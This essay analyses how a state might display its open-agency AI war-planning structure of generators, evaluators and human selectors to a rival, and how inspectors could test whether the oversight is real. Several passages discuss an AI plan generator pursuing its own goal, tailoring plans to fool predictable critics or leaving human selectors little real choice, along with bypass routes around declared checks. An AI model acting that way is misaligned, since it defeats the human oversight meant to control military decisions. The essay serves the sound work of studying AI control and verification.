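# Showing a rival state how AI plans are proposed, evaluated and chosen: what it reveals and how to test it

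## The division of roles, and why a state would show it to a rival

In an open agency, separate AI systems propose, criticise, carry out and monitor plans, and humans choose among them. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* presents this as a safer way to use powerful AI on large tasks than giving the whole task to one autonomous system. A government that plans military operations this way could show a rival how it proposes, evaluates and chooses its plans, in the hope that the rival will worry less about machines starting a war by themselves.

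Such a display may not give the rival good reason to worry less, since an organisation chart with a box marked "human approval" is easy to draw. Anyone judging the display has to ask what it reveals about the other side's intentions, and whether the critics and humans in it decide anything.

The declaring state shows its decision structure to a rival, the inspecting state, which examines it. A generator is an AI system that produces candidate plans for a stated goal. An evaluator is an AI system that criticises, scores or rejects plans it did not write. A selector is a human who adopts one of the plans put forward or refuses them all. Evaluators and selectors have formal authority if they hold the right, on paper, to approve or reject a plan, and real authority if different verdicts from them would lead to different actions. An evaluator or selector with only formal authority is called decorative.

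### From goal to action

The process begins when a person writes a goal into a prompt, the input to which the generator (a generative model) responds. The prompt may also include a budget, a rough sketch of the plan wanted, or precedents for its general shape. Because the goal is kept outside the model, people can read and replace it. An old worry about corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to accept correction) is that an agent with its own goal may resist having it changed. Drexler expects this design to ease that worry, because a planning model just responds to the next prompt.

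The generator then writes many deliberately varied plans. Drexler draws here on the familiar fact that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give different outputs to the same prompt, and that users discard most of the output. At this stage a plan is only a document, and writing it does not put it into effect.

Evaluators compare the plans and look for faults, and Drexler wants these evaluators to be diverse and independent of one another. Because other systems will carry out the chosen plan, each generator must explain its plan in a form those systems can interpret, and people can usually interpret it too. Drexler considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

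The first essay is vague about who then chooses a plan, and commenters interpreted it differently. One assumed that people would be consulted on every decision, while another thought a model of their preferences could stand in for them. Drexler's follow-up of March 2023, *Role Architectures*, states explicitly that humans make the choices, and that AI systems support them with evaluations and explanations. The difference matters a great deal to an inspector, because a model's prediction that a minister would approve a plan does not mean that the minister has approved it.

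Agents with narrow tasks carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each within a schedule and a budget. Other systems monitor the results and guide revision of the plan. Much of the safety case in *Role Architectures* depends on this monitoring and revision. The AI systems need only do roughly what people intend most of the time, as long as no single proposal, evaluation or action carries high stakes and somebody can still change course after a mistake. Military plans make these conditions harder to meet because a missile, unlike a fuel convoy, usually can't be turned back halfway.

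Drexler argues against a picture of AI centred on a single agent, which he calls the unitary agent. Its goals and plans are internal. The goals may include gaining power, the plans may be in a form no human could read, and the agent acts on them itself. People who want to control it face one capable and perhaps deceptive opponent. An inspector could see the requests it receives and the orders it issues, but little in between. In an open agency, the inspector would have more to examine, because the goal, the candidate plans, the criticisms, the choice and the resulting order all exist as separate items. An office that keeps these items together and linked for each decision has a planning record.

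Drexler warns in the essay that the architecture describes roles and the relationships between them, but doesn't specify which systems fill the roles. Models of any capability could fill any or all of them. *Role Architectures* adds that when two roles are similar, giving the same model a different prompt may be enough. An inspector therefore cannot infer that a system with a limited role has limited capabilities, or that two roles on a chart are filled by two different systems.

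A second evaluator helps less if it tends to miss the same bad plans as the first. If each evaluator misses one bad plan in ten and their misses are independent, only one bad plan in a hundred gets past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second is a copy of the same model, prone to the same misses, the figure stays near one in ten. An office could truthfully declare two evaluators in either case, so the number of evaluators alone doesn't show how many bad plans get through.

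### Two objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has objected that a single component of such a design may contain the whole alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually intend. The generator is the most likely component. If a task is so hard that people need AI to plan it, the planner has to foresee obstacles, including other people's reactions, and find ways around them. A system that can do this has much of what made the unitary agent worrying. Limiting it to proposing plans does not change that, and it might write plans whose real purpose no evaluator spots.

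Drexler's answer depends on what each component is in a position to do, and doesn't assume that the components are weak or trustworthy. The generator neither chooses nor executes plans. It has to put its plan in writing, where it is compared with many others and usually rejected. If every critic misses a flaw, execution still begins with a small step, on a limited budget, and under monitors that had no part in writing the plan.

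Dividing the roles works well when the generator only makes mistakes, because independent critics are likely to catch scattered errors. It works much less well when the generator is pursuing a goal of its own. A generator that can predict how the critics score can tailor its plans to them, and if the critics are copies of the generator, they may not object at all. The inspecting state can accept some of this weakness, since it has not come to certify the AI as safe. But it does care whether humans decide, and a generator can leave them little to decide without breaking any rule. For example, if all three plans that reach a human selector recommend the same strike at different hours, the selector chooses only the timing.

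The other objection, from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, is that systems that act without waiting for humans will tend to beat systems that wait. A firm or army that makes its systems wait therefore risks losing to one that has stopped doing so.

Drexler concedes that a unitary agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving or board games. He thinks large undertakings are different because planning, management, execution and auditing are separate jobs in any case, and merging them into one opaque process would have major drawbacks for an illusory gain in simplicity. *Role Architectures* adds that extra cross-checks require computing time rather than salaries. He expects some people to build dangerous agents, and wants others to deploy systems that together make catastrophic goals unachievable. He admits this may take more human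 coordination than anyone can easily get.

The strength of this objection depends on how much time there is to decide. A week of human deliberation adds little delay to a factory that takes two years to build, but a radar operator with four minutes can't wait for it. Most military planning falls between these cases, and AI is shortening the time it takes. A declaring state under pressure to decide quickly has a reason to keep the slow, presentable route for visitors and build a faster one beside it. Inspectors should therefore look for a bypass, meaning any route by which a plan becomes an order without passing the declared evaluators and selectors.

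### Thunderforge

Parts of the design already exist in American war planning. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system named Thunderforge (DefenseScoop, 2025). Scale AI provides applications built on AI agents, the defence firm Anduril provides its Lattice software platform, and Microsoft provides a large language model. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in those regions.

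The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, says AI agents would "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". Staff officers call a candidate plan a course of action, and refining one requires finding its flaws. Software would therefore do much of an evaluator's job on war plans. This only partly resembles an open agency, because the announcement doesn't specify whether staff officers or other software would propose the courses of action.

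By October 2026 the system was in use at both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying an item from the trade publication Breaking Defense. The agents build simulation scenarios in hours, a job that used to take weeks of specialist coding. Planning teams completed mission analysis, the early stage at which a staff works out what its task requires, 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The 36% figure is best read as a vendor's claim, because the item promotes an eBook by Scale AI, the figure also appears in the title of a page the company sponsored, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, and neither the item nor the page names the "leading defense research organization" behind the tests.

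Scale AI promises that the agents work "always under human oversight". That could describe a colonel who reads every rejected plan or one who clicks through a queue of them. The eBook lists automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without examining it, among the risks that commands must manage. *Media Monitor* also cites the US military's Joint Warfighting Concept, which holds that the force that out-thinks its opponent and decides faster wins. This doctrine is close to Gwern's objection.

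### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to want to see inside each other's planning, have so far exchanged only statements about human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this passage as the precedent for later statements. The agreement does not cover conventional forces or the planning that leads a president to a nuclear decision, and it included no procedure for checking compliance.

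Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced broader language, with weaker evidence of agreement. A summary of the talks by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reported Xi as saying that "AI must be kept under human control", but no joint text contains those words. In the account by China's state news agency Xinhua, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Donald Trump responded that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, but he did not mention human control.

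Both governments confirmed that the visit led to agreement on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but their accounts use different terms for the subject. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence", a term the two leaders had supposedly agreed on, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The fact sheet also does not define "incident". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

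Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures because they have no enforcement or verification mechanism. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps by which rivals try to reduce opacity and talk more easily, so that neither enters a war by mistake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the aim similarly, as a move from opacity towards transparency between the two leading AI powers.

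The most recent promise is the most specific and the least documented. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions "other safeguards" but lists none, and describes no means of checking. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

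None of these statements, from 2024 to Shenzhen, includes a way for one side to check whether the other is keeping its word. Even inspectors on site would find that hard because the wording is so vague. The statements don't define "major", and "involved" could describe an officer who spends a morning examining a plan closely or one who approves it unread.

Showing the division of roles might help a government support its promise to keep humans in control. Any government can make that promise, so a rival can't tell from the promise alone whether it is sincere. This hurts an honest government, because a rival that believes the other side's machines may act within minutes has a reason to let its own machines act sooner, which makes both sides less safe. With an open agency, the honest government can also show its written goals, the plans that evaluators rejected, and the plans that humans refused.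 Drexler's *Role Architectures* is mainly about making AI safe for the people who use it, but it connects that work to human cooperation and strategic stability.

A state also has reasons to hold back. Its planning records are full of war plans, so any display would need structured transparency, meaning methods that let an outsider learn an agreed fact and little else. A dishonest government wants the same credit as an honest one, so it will also readily offer a display.

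### An office to inspect

A hypothetical planning office in the declaring state's armed forces handles 50 requests a month, from moving fuel between depots to answering a foreign patrol near a disputed island. Its generators write 1,000 candidate plans, an average of 20 per request. Its evaluators reject 850 and pass 150, about three per request, to three human selectors. The selectors adopt one plan for each of 45 requests, and those plans become orders. The other five requests end the month without a plan. If the selectors share the work equally, each reads 50 plans a month.

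In the disputed island example, the request is for a way to keep a ferry route open for two weeks without using force. Some of the 20 plans use escorts, some move the route, and one proposes a telephone call to the other side's coastguard. One evaluator rejects an escort plan because it would bring a frigate within three miles of the foreign patrol. Another finds errors in a plan's fuel figures. Three plans pass evaluation, and a selector picks one that keeps the escorts at a distance and starts with a single day's sailings. Monitoring systems report on that day before the second begins. The planning record for the request includes all of this, even the proposal for the telephone call, which was never made.

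An office where the commander decides everything in advance can produce the same monthly totals as one where the roles are really divided. Suppose the declaring state shows a visiting delegation that 1,000 plans were generated in a month, the evaluators passed 150 of them (rejecting 85%), and the selectors approved 45 of those (rejecting 70%). A second office could report the same totals even though its commander settles each matter before the request goes in. The generator writes up the plan the commander wants and adds 19 fillers. The evaluators pass that plan along with two weak ones, and the selector approves the commander's choice. For the five requests that end without a plan, the office picks five that nobody cared about.

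## What a visible division of roles can reveal about intentions

Even if an inspector is satisfied that the critics and selectors in the first office really decide, and that no commander settles everything beforehand as in the second, the inspector learns only how the declaring state makes its plans, not what it wants. An office where everyone does their job properly could still produce a plan for an invasion. If it were asked for a plan to seize the disputed island before the rival can reinforce it, the generators would write 20 plans, the evaluators would reject those that land troops at low tide, and the selector would choose the best of the rest.

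Drexler allows for this, since the threats he lists include dangerous agents "under human direction" as well as autonomous ones. How a state decides still matters to its rival, because reliable human choice makes a false alarm or a faulty model less likely to start a war nobody wanted. But human control does not by itself reduce the separate danger of deliberate attack. A state could run a genuine open agency whether it is benign, meaning it would leave the rival alone once it felt safe, or hostile, meaning it would attack or coerce the rival whenever it judged the likely losses acceptable.

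### What the planning record could show

The goal prompt comes closest to a statement of aims. In the ferry example, the rival can tell from the words "without using force" that somebody ruled out force before any software was used. But each prompt covers one small task, such as moving fuel to a coastal depot, which could be part of an exercise, a defence or an invasion. A year of prompts, 600 at the office's usual rate, would show more, because an invasion also needs bridging equipment, field hospitals and landing craft, and somebody has to request plans for all of them. A serious defence also needs most of these, though not landing craft.

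Candidate plans are much weaker evidence of intentions. The office asks its generators for deliberately varied plans and drops 955 of every 1,000. A rival who finds a missile strike among the 955 learns only that the software can produce one. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, notes that several studies and war games have found that large language models can push decisions towards escalation, including nuclear use. Aggressive drafts might therefore reflect the tendencies of a model the ministry bought rather than the government's intentions.

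Human staffs also write alarming plans that reveal little about what their governments want. The best-known case is War Plan Red, the American plan for war with the British Empire. The historian John Major traces its history in *War Plan Red*. Under the version approved in 1930, the US Army would invade Canada on several fronts and take Montreal, Quebec and Winnipeg. If that went well, the Marines would seize Jamaica, Bermuda and the Bahamas. The stated objective was to expel Britain from the Americas and eliminate it as a strong competitor in foreign trade.

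A British inspector who read that in 1931 could easily have wrongly concluded that the United States was hostile. An army spokesman had said in 1928 that war with Britain seemed "highly improbable in the near future". The army wanted to think the case through because only British sea power could bring an attack to the continental United States. The plan also let the War Department test its general mobilisation scheme, which foresaw an army of 4.6 million when the regular army at home had about 102,700 men. The Chief of Staff declared the plan obsolete in October 1936, and by 1939 a senior naval planner was calling it "largely useless work".

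Even the war aims in the plan are poor evidence. History News Network's *Behind Its Warm Front, the United States Made Cold Calculations to Subdue Canada* quotes the aim that the American planners attributed to Britain, which was to eliminate the United States as an important commercial rival. The planners gave their own side almost exactly the same aim, so they seem to have imagined a single trade war and attributed its aim to both sides.

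Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan's 1890 plan for an American naval war with Britain assumed a fleet of twelve battleships. The navy had only one, still under construction, but its secretary was asking for twelve. Crawford, in *US Naval Plans for War with the United Kingdom in the 1890s*, reads the plan as partly a justification or test of that request. In 1894 the Naval War College set war with Britain as the summer problem for its students. A rival who obtained these documents would have been reading a plan written partly to support a budget request, and a student exercise.

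States usually have a plan whether or not they go on to attack, so the existence of a plan does little to distinguish hostile states from benign ones.

### Why plans fail and which ones win

The reasons people give for rejecting plans can reveal more, provided the inspector separates doubts that a plan would work from objections to its aim. War Plan Red's planners had wanted to send 25,000 men by sea to capture Halifax, the Canadian port through which British reinforcements would arrive. The director of Military Intelligence advised against it in 1929 because the Royal Navy would already be there, and the final plan kept the expedition only as an option for the President to decide on. His objection was that the attack would fail, which would no longer apply if the United States had a stronger navy. Nobody in Major's account objects that the United States had no reason to attack Halifax.

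Suppose that 40 of the 850 plans the evaluators reject in a month would have had the declaring state fire first. If the usual reason is poor air cover, the rival should expect to see such plans again once the air cover improves. If the usual reason is that the plan uses more force than the goal justifies, and the plan would probably have worked, the state has rejected a plan a hostile state would want. One such rejection is weak evidence, but chance is a hard explanation to accept when different officers give the same reason month after month in different disputes.

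AI evaluators complicate this, because developers often train their models to object to violence. An evaluator's restraint may reflect the choices of the company that built it rather than those of the government, and a new version could remove it. Human selectors refuse 105 plans a month that the evaluators have passed. These refusals are better evidence of the government's intentions, especially when the evaluators had judged the plan workable.

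A rival state can learn about the selector from an adopted plan only by comparing it with the alternatives. If the selector keeps the escorts at a distance when closer escorts would have been cheaper and more reliable, it has given up those advantages to avoid a confrontation. If every proposed plan was mild, choosing a mild one shows nothing about the selector.

Revisions to a plan show what an office does when things go well. If the first day's sailings pass quietly and the foreign patrol withdraws, one office might end the escorts early, while another might move them three miles closer and ask for a plan to keep them there permanently. The original plan allowed for a rival who might resist, so its caution could have come from fear of the patrol. A revision made after the patrol has left is better evidence of how much the state wants.

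### Signals and indices

The declaring state chose to show the rival all of this evidence, and did so with an audience in mind. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are words or actions whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, and a liar can send them as easily as an honest person. Indices are words or actions that carry some evidence of their own, because observers believe they are tied to what the actor can do or intends to do. A minister's promise not to invade is a signal, while a navy's lack of landing craft is an index, though the navy could later build them.

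An organisation chart with a human at the end is clearly a signal. A planning record that the armed forces actually work from is closer to an index, since ships need orders and those orders have to come from some plan. But Jervis also pointed out that people who know which indices an observer watches can manipulate them. Generative AI makes this easier for written records. Forging 1,000 plausible plans a month, complete with criticisms, would once have taken a large staff of officers and now takes mostly computing time. Ship movements and burned fuel are still expensive to fake, so a record is a better index where it matches them.

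Costly signals can also be credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending at the outset on something like mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for only if they break it.

Fearon's distinction covers foreign policy interests in general, and much of the later research concerns threats. Reassurance is different because the sender is trying to show that it does not want a fight. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A benign state might accept that inspectors will learn something useful about its planning, because it values a calmer rival more than the secrets, whereas a hostile state needs the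 secrets for its attack. The gesture has to be risky enough to deter the hostile state but not the benign one. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

### How far one display should move the rival

An observer needs to estimate how likely a benign state is to open its decision structure and how likely a hostile one is. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the opening is if the state is benign than if it is hostile. The observer then multiplies its prior odds that the state is benign by this ratio to get the odds after the display.

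Suppose the inspecting state starts at even odds and judges that a benign state would open its structure with probability 0.6 and a hostile one with probability 0.4, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Of 100 benign and 100 hostile states, 60 benign and 40 hostile ones would open. Seeing a state open therefore raises the probability that it is benign from 50% to 60%, which is a small gain for what might be years of negotiation.

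Suppose something makes opening unattractive to a hostile state, so that the probability of it opening falls to 0.1. The same 60 benign states open, but only 10 hostile ones do. The ratio rises to 6, and belief in benign intent rises to 86% (60 out of 70). A general who would take bombers off alert at 75% confidence should do so after this display but not after the first.

Refusing to open is also evidence. With the first pair of figures, 40 benign and 60 hostile states refuse, so belief in benign intent drops to 40% after a refusal. With the second pair, 40 benign and 90 hostile states refuse, and belief drops to 31%. Anything that makes an opening more reassuring therefore also makes a refusal look worse, which disadvantages a benign state with ordinary military reasons for secrecy.

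The starting point matters just as much. A rival who starts at 20% reaches only 27% if the ratio is 1.5, and 60% if it is 6. No data set supplies the probabilities themselves, so analysts have to argue for them, and most of that argument will be about the hostile state's figure.

### What would make opening costlier for a hostile state

A hostile state gives up nothing by having real critics, because it also wants plans that work. An evaluator that spots a fuel shortage is as useful to an invader as to a coastguard. A visible division of roles can therefore reveal intentions only if a hostile state would lose something by letting its rival look.

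A hostile state that plans its attack in the displayed office may lose the element of surprise, so it will want to plan elsewhere. Brandon Yoder and William Spaniel argue in *Costly Concealment* (2022) that keeping up a cooperative front while making hostile policy in secret is burdensome, so even the front can reveal something about a state's intentions. In the planning office, the burden would come from coordination, because secret planners can't consult the colleagues who run the displayed system, and both groups may need the same tankers on the same day.

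How much a visible division of roles hinders a hostile state depends on what the displayed office controls. Secret planners would constantly have to work around an office that commands every ship and fuel depot in the region, but an office that schedules repairs would barely affect them. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a receiver often can't tell which issue lies behind a cooperative act, and that a hostile sender has reason to pass off cooperation on something minor as evidence about something major. An inspector should therefore assume that a hostile state is about as likely as a benign one to show a repair office.

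A state could also commit itself in advance, for example by passing a law that requires commanders to refuse any order without a planning record. This would not disadvantage an honest government, but a hostile one would face confused or disobedient officers when it attacked. It might, however, repeal the law just beforehand.

Yoder finds few such devices in the research on reassurance. Most gestures that scholars recommend, such as unilateral arms cuts or building less efficient defensive weapons, also weaken the honest state that makes them. Opening a planning office has the same drawback, because third countries may learn from what leaks. If this risk cuts the benign state's probability of opening from 0.6 to 0.2 while the hostile state's stays at 0.1, an opening raises the rival's belief that the state is benign to only 67%, and most benign states don't open their offices at all.

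Public opinion does less to make assurances credible than it does for threats. Voters may punish a leader who threatens and backs down, but Yoder cites experiments in which they punish broken assurances less, or not at all. A doctoral dissertation, *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that leaders convince an adversary by visibly giving up some control over domestic politics, which puts their own political position at risk. On that view, a government would reassure its rival more by opening the planning record to its own opposition or courts than by giving foreign officers a tour. A government with no opposition would have to find some other way to risk its position.

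Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of cost to sunk costs and tied hands: instalment costs, which the sender goes on paying in the future, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, all four improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Giving the rival a right to visit every month for five years would be an instalment cost, and far harder for a state with hostile intentions to bear than one afternoon's visit to a prepared room. Software that logs every decision could be a reducible cost, because a government recovers some of the expense if it goes on using the software to audit its own planning, but not if it abandons the process it displayed.

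By these standards, the current arrangements between Washington and Beijing reveal very little about intentions. Lonergan observes that the planned dialogue and incident channel would neither restrain AI innovation nor change the balance of AI power. A hostile government would agree to them about as readily as a benign one, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. It could make the same vague promises of human control just as easily. Su and colleagues report that even for nuclear decisions, states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

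### What open governments have revealed

Rivals have never had an open agency to study, but they have long watched democracies argue about war. The evidence that this helps them is mixed, and most of it concerns resolve (willingness to fight) rather than benign intent.

Kenneth Schultz argued in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999) that visible democratic institutions can reveal a government's intentions. An opposition party wants to win the next election and usually gains by attacking the government. If it supports the government's threat anyway, foreign states can infer that the government is likely to carry it out. If it objects, they may suspect a bluff. Schultz found that states threatened by democracies were less likely to resist, as this account predicts.

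Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser disputed the finding in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They re-examined the data sets behind such results and found that many of the cases were not coercive threats. In a data set of actual threats, democracies did no better than other states. This seriously weakens the claim that open institutions make threats more credible, because it removes much of the evidence for it, though it does not refute the theory.

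Even if Schultz is right, the argument applies poorly to a planning office. An opposition party's support is informative because the party has its own reasons to object. An AI evaluator isn't trying to win an election, and the government it criticises can replace it. Moreover, a rival may find it useful to learn that the other side means its threats, but it won't be reassured.

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argue in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999) that openness can make a crisis worse. An open society produces a lot of noise, belligerent statements get more attention than conciliatory ones, and observers pick out whatever confirms their fears. A planning office that produces 12,000 candidate plans a year would be an extreme case, because one alarming plan would be enough to confirm a suspicious analyst's fears. If Canadian newspapers had obtained War Plan Red in 1931, they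 would probably have led with the plan for war rather than the army's view that war was improbable.

Research on domestic policy is more encouraging. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' choices at home shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. McManus and coauthors later argued, in an article that Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises, that domestic policies are often better than arms cuts for building trust, because they give evidence of a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation. The end of the Cold War fits this argument well. Mikhail Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and over the next two years the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000. American officials began to believe that the Soviet Union was changing before the two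 sides signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987.

An open agency has only part of this advantage. A government can set up independent critics for its own benefit, whatever the rival does, much as Gorbachev loosened censorship partly to reduce corruption. But showing the critics at work on military plans exposes the government to exploitation. Also, anyone who read a newspaper or met an emigrant could see the Soviet reforms, whereas a foreign inspector can see a war-planning office only by invitation.

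### Intentions can change

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can rarely be confident that their peers mean well, even with evidence of this sort. He argues that intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide them, and that everything outsiders can observe is compatible with both good and bad intentions. Even a correct reading may become outdated, because leaders and circumstances change.

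Charles Glaser and others replied that states don't need that much confidence. States act on probabilities, which evidence can shift without settling the matter. This seems right for most of the decisions a display could affect. The general with the bombers, for example, needs 75% confidence rather than proof. Rosato's position remains strong for decisions that are hard to undo, such as scrapping a weapon that would take ten years to rebuild.

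His point about change is harder to answer. Belief in benign intent was 86% after the more informative display. If a benign government has a one-in-ten chance of turning hostile each year, and we ignore changes in the other direction, that belief falls to a little over 60% after three years, roughly its level right after the weak display.

Shifts in power make a state's intentions harder to read. Yoder argues that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its goals, because early hostility would provoke stronger states into holding it back. American observers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order but would have behaved the same way if it were waiting until it was stronger. The same caution is warranted when a state opens its planning office while its military AI lags behind and it expects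 to catch up soon.

Democracies may offer less protection against abrupt policy changes than they once seemed to. Constraints on leaders are supposed to prevent such changes, and *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) discusses how polarisation affects this and other democratic advantages. According to the University of Oxford's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*, Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown found that growing polarisation in the United States undermines foreign confidence in its commitments, including its nuclear guarantees, whichever party is in power. In this case, what foreigners can see of American politics makes them less sure what the country will do in future.

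AI software can change faster than conventional forces. Raising an armoured division takes years and is hard to hide, but a state might replace a cautious evaluator with a permissive one in an afternoon without changing the organisation chart. The Center for a New American Security's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warned that the spread of military AI could make it harder for policymakers to judge their adversaries' capabilities and intentions.

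Continuing access helps with some of this. An inspector who returns every month could notice that goal prompts no longer rule out force, or that selectors have begun adopting kinds of plans they used to reject. Ending the visits would also be a warning, though an ambiguous one. But a newly hostile government could continue the visits, keep the old evaluators and selectors in place, and stop acting on their decisions.

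## What it means for an evaluator or selector to have real authority

Evaluators and selectors have only formal authority if the government ignores their decisions. To detect this, an inspector needs a testable definition of real authority. The test is whether a different order would have followed if one verdict had changed and everything else about the request had stayed the same. In the ferry example, where an evaluator rejected the frigate escort, the inspector would ask whether a selector could have adopted that plan if the evaluator had passed it. The inspector would also ask whether the frigate would have stayed in port if the selector had refused every plan on the list.

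The number of plans an evaluator rejects is not a reliable measure of its authority. An evaluator that rejects nothing for a year may have no influence, or the generators may have learned what it rejects and stopped writing such plans, in which case it affects every order the office issues. A high rejection rate is also weak evidence of authority, because the rejected plans may be filler, as in the office where the commander settles each matter beforehand.

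A verdict can also matter for some requests and not for others. A selector might freely decide how fuel moves between depots but have no say over missiles, so an inspector who finds real authority should record which requests it covers.

### Why the better-informed party often decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision. They built an economic model to explain why people with formal authority often lack real authority.

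In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects. Neither knows at first which are good, and some are so bad that neither wants to choose blindly, but each can put effort into finding out more. If the superior succeeds, she carries out the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends the project he likes best, and she approves it because she has no better candidate and his favourite usually has some value for her too. He then has real authority, although she holds all the formal authority and could overrule him.

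Let E be the chance that the superior becomes informed, e the chance that the subordinate does, and B the superior's benefit from her own favourite project. The subordinate's favourite brings her, on average, a fraction α of that benefit. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose a selector in the planning office has time to think through one request in five. The generators find a workable plan for nine requests in ten, and their favourite is worth 70% as much to her as her own would be. She decides 20% of the requests herself. The generators decide 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and for the other 8% nobody has a plan worth adopting. If her own favourite is worth 100 points, approving the generators' plans for the requests she hasn't thought through gives her an average of about 70 points per request (20 + 0.72 × 70 = 70.4). Refusing those plans would leave her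 with only 20. Even a conscientious selector would therefore approve most plans on trust, and the generators would make most of the decisions.

Aghion and Tirole's main model assumes that each party's favourite project does the other no harm. Few selectors of military plans can take that for granted, because a generator's favourite plan might start a war. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the projects would harm the superior. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project and that she can check immediately. A selector with only ten minutes could do something similar by refusing any escort plan that lacks a plotted course keeping every ship ten miles from the patrol. She still wouldn't know which plan was best, but she would keep control over the outcome she fears most.

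Several conditions shift control towards subordinates, and a military planning office is likely to have most of them. A superior who handles too many matters learns little about each, and an urgent decision leaves no time to investigate. People who join late are also in a weak position. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they waited for the finished text before getting involved. A selector in the planning office joins late by design, because the evaluators have already cut 20 plans to three by the time she sees a request. If cheap software led the office to take on 500 requests a month instead of 50, each selector would have 500 plans to read instead of 50, with the same formal authority.

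The subordinate may also prefer the superior to stay uninformed. In the model, he can share information that would make her research easier, but he does so only if he gains more from her being well informed than from making the decision himself. When their aims differ widely, he withholds it. Superiors sometimes have a good reason to remain partly uninformed, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled works less hard at finding good projects. A language model is unlikely to reduce its effort for this reason, so an office whose plans come from AI has less reason to keep its selectors uninformed. The selectors need information that doesn't come from the generator, and evaluators are the obvious source.

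### A vote that could not change the result

Even a well-informed evaluator can be powerless because of how an office combines verdicts. The standard example is Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, from 1958 to 1973. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

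Luxembourg could change the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes. But each of the other states had an even number of votes, so their total was always even. With 10 votes, a proposal failed whether or not Luxembourg supported it, and with 12 it passed without Luxembourg. Luxembourg's vote didn't matter in any of the 32 ways the other five states could divide.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that the simple 12-vote rule applied only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, a condition textbooks often leave out. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six states also had to agree. If only Germany, France and Italy were in favour, they had the 12 votes but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. This was the only one of the 32 cases in which Luxembourg's vote mattered under this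 rule.

Luxembourg also had influence that vote counts don't measure. If the three Benelux countries chose a common position by majority and then voted together, Luxembourg had as much power as Belgium or the Netherlands. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the other governments talking and proposed a compromise.

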